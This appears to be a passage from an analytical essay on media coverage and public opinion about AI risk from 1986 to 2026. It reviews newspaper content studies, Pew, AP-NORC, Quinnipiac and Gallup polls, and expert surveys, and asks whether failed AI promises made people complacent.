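*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) covers thirty years of *The New York Times*, starting in 1986, a period that includes the collapse of expert systems. Fast and Horvitz collected more than 8,000 paragraphs mentioning AI or robots and paid online workers to label the hopes and fears in each one. Complaints about a lack of progress peaked in 1988, and coverage of AI then shrank to its lowest point in 1995. Fear of losing control of AI grew later, and its share of AI articles eventually rose to more than three times its 1980s level. Even so, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

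The bust of the 1980s may have made journalists dismiss the danger of powerful AI, but any such effect wore off as the technology improved. However, the workers who labeled the coverage found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if one of three workers chose it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong.

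### Industry sources and the alarm after ChatGPT

British coverage in 2018 did more to spread companies' promises. *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen and Nielsen, examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). About a third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities, and 12% of articles mentioned Elon Musk. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem a company proposed to solve.

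Warnings became about three times as frequent, relative to other language, in news coverage of AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, covering the six months before the release and the six months after it. They used software that identifies the kind of situation a word describes and the roles within it, such as who gives a warning and what it is about. The share of articles with at least one danger-related term in a sentence about AI rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

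The later articles also mentioned AI more often, an average of 11.8 times instead of 8.8, which gave them more chances to mention danger. But danger-related terms rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all the language the software classified, so longer discussions of AI do not explain the whole increase.

Readers probably noticed the change in volume more. The sites went from 132 AI articles a month to 842, so the number that mentioned danger rose from about 50 a month to about 380. Some of this growth may not be real, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones.

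Two people also read 400 sentences containing danger-related terms, half from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Many of the later sentences were about fraud, other misuse or unspecified dangers. Extinction remained a minor subject. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of how news media in six regions cover AI's negative impacts, found existential risks in 6.7% of the North American coverage it examined and 9.0% of the European coverage.

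Researchers disagree about whether the news mostly promotes AI or mostly frightens people about it. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen concludes that coverage is generally positive and often accepts companies' claims at face value. He cites a review of 30 studies that found largely positive evaluations of AI, though most of this research predates the chatbot boom. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt describes an "AI panic", in which journalists emphasise extinction over current problems.

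Both descriptions can be accurate because they fit different kinds of article. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) summarises research on English-language coverage of tools like ChatGPT, in which business articles tended to be positive or neutral, while articles about security and regulation tended to be neutral or negative. The findings also depend on which outlets a study includes. Earlier studies relied heavily on *The New York Times*, whereas Ryazanov and colleagues excluded paywalled sites.

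Some of the disagreement comes from how studies define hype. Bareis, who studied *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024, counted predictions of an apocalypse as hype, whereas Vicsek and colleagues would not. The definition affects any conclusion about risk perception because articles that promise miracles and articles that predict disaster probably push readers' sense of danger in opposite directions, even though both assume very capable AI.

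### American concern since 2021

In November 2021, the public was already more negative about AI than the leading newspapers were. Benefits still outweighed costs in the three American papers' combined coverage, but twice as many Americans were mainly concerned about AI as were mainly excited. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows Pew's full series.

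| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose in a single jump between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT spread and the news covered AI's dangers more often, and it has hardly changed since. The June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small changes after 2023 could easily be chance. The comparison with 2021 is a little rough because Pew asked that year about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition, as Roser (2026) notes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*.

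Roser compares five American surveys that recruited people at random, because polls that anyone can join online can be badly wrong. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones, though the wording makes a large difference to the totals. Pew, for example, offers a middle answer, which 37% of people chose in 2026. In a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026, 55% of people expected AI to do more harm than good, and 34% expected more good.

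### The pace of AI and human survival

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 US adults interviewed between 24 and 28 September 2026 by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 8% said "too slow", and about a quarter thought the pace was right.

This result counts against the idea that disappointing products convinced the public that AI had stalled, because people who believed that would be unlikely to say AI was developing too fast. But respondents may have been thinking of how quickly companies build data centres or add chatbots to their products, which can happen even if the technology isn't improving.

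Quinnipiac asked about extinction the same month, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser takes the total of 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk, which is fair if "risk" includes remote possibilities. The phrase "could potentially" makes it easy to express concern, and a person who put the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably be very concerned, so the answers do not measure how likely people think extinction is. But they fit poorly with Newton's view that most people had dismissed extinction as fantasy.

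Both polls followed Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, mention that even AI company leaders wanted to slow down. If these warnings increased public concern, people had not learned to ignore them. Checking whether they did would require answers to the same questions from before September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, describes a rapid increase in concern. Pew's June survey was too early to detect it.

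Views of AI risk also differ by political party. In YouGov's poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Supporters of both parties have seen much the same products succeed and fail, so broken promises are unlikely to explain the gap. Republicans may have been following President Trump, who had called talk of risks to humanity a hoax.

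### Experts and other countries

AI researchers have tended to think that the public expects too much of AI. For *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a group chaired by the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks asked researchers whether the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. Seventy-nine percent said it does not, and the group concluded that perceptions were inflated. However, the question did not distinguish overestimates from underestimates, and only 36% of respondents to the wider survey chose to answer this part. The people who answered may have been those most annoyed by hype. The survey also predates most of the growth in METR's time horizons, so beliefs that seemed inflated to researchers then may be closer to the truth now.

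The public and AI researchers may disagree less about AI's danger than about its capability. In the 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Quinnipiac measured the public's concern, while this survey measured researchers' probability estimates, so the results can't show which group is more worried. They also don't support the idea that the public is frightened and experts are relaxed.

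Americans are more worried about AI than people in much of the world. In 34 of the 37 countries in a Gallup survey published in September 2026, more adults felt positive than negative about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Worry was high in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Gallup named this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). In the United States, about half of adults use chatbots and a quarter use them every day (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

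Failed products alone can't easily explain this pattern, because people in most countries use similar chatbots with similar faults. Frequent users see more of AI's mistakes, but they also see more of what it can do, and either experience could worry them. The international results also depend on the question, since a person can like AI and still expect it to put people out of work. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a mixture of excitement and concern in a separate Pew survey of 37 countries, with pessimism about jobs and inequality.

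### Whether broken promises made people complacent

Americans' concern about AI did not fall after prominent failures. This counts against a simple false-alarm effect, in which broken promises or unfulfilled warnings make people complacent. Concern barely changed between 2021 and 2022, when disappointment was more common than hype in the leading newspapers. It was 50% two months before GPT-5 launched and 52% ten months after. It also stayed high after the open letter of March 2023, although no catastrophe followed.

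The polls do not rule out a weaker effect, because nobody knows how concerned people would have been without the disappointments. Suppose ChatGPT's abilities alone would have raised concern by 20 points and disappointment with AI lowered it by 6. Pew would have recorded a 14-point rise, as it did between 2022 and 2023, and its results would not have shown the effect of disappointment.

National totals can also hide changes in opposite directions. If 5% of Americans became complacent after GPT-5 and another 5% became alarmed, the total would stay the same. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, so it could in principle check whether individuals changed their minds, as the AAA Foundation did with its group of 316 drivers.

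Pew's results are also hard to interpret because the question covers many kinds of worry. One person may fear that AI will work well enough to take her job, and another that it will give him the wrong medical advice. A failed product could ease the first fear and strengthen the second, leaving overall concern unchanged.

Broken promises could also increase concern about AI by making people distrust the companies that build it. Someone who thinks these companies exaggerate and cut corners has reason both to doubt their next product launch and to worry about what they will release. The polls fit this explanation about as well as they fit the view that broken promises had no effect.

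### Trust in AI companies and the views of officials

To separate these explanations, polls would need to ask people whom they believe. Pew's annual question, AP-NORC's question about pace and Quinnipiac's question about survival all measure attitudes to AI itself. AP-NORC also asked about trust in politicians. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well and 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with it. These answers mainly concern competence and are weak evidence of whether people believe an AI company's statements.

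A more useful poll would ask people whether they believe a company when it says its new model can do expert work, and whether they believe the same company when it says the model is dangerous. People who rejected both statements might distrust the company. People who accepted only the warning might find a company more believable when it says something that could hurt its sales. The poll would also ask about the same statements from university researchers, for comparison.

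Polls of the general public provide almost no evidence about policymakers' views. Congress has 535 members in a country of more than 250 million adults, so a survey of a few thousand people will rarely include one. News coverage offers a little indirect evidence. Of the 35 articles in Vicsek and colleagues' sample that quoted politicians or government officials, 63% stressed costs, compared with 30% of those that quoted people from companies. This does not suggest that AI's shortcomings had reassured officials. But journalists often quote officials when something has gone wrong or new rules are under discussion, so the articles may not reflect what officials usually thought.

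Voters' opinions can influence officials who do not share them. About eight in ten adults said in an AP-NORC poll that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. A legislator who decided after a disappointing product launch that AI needed no oversight would disagree with most Democrats and Republicans.
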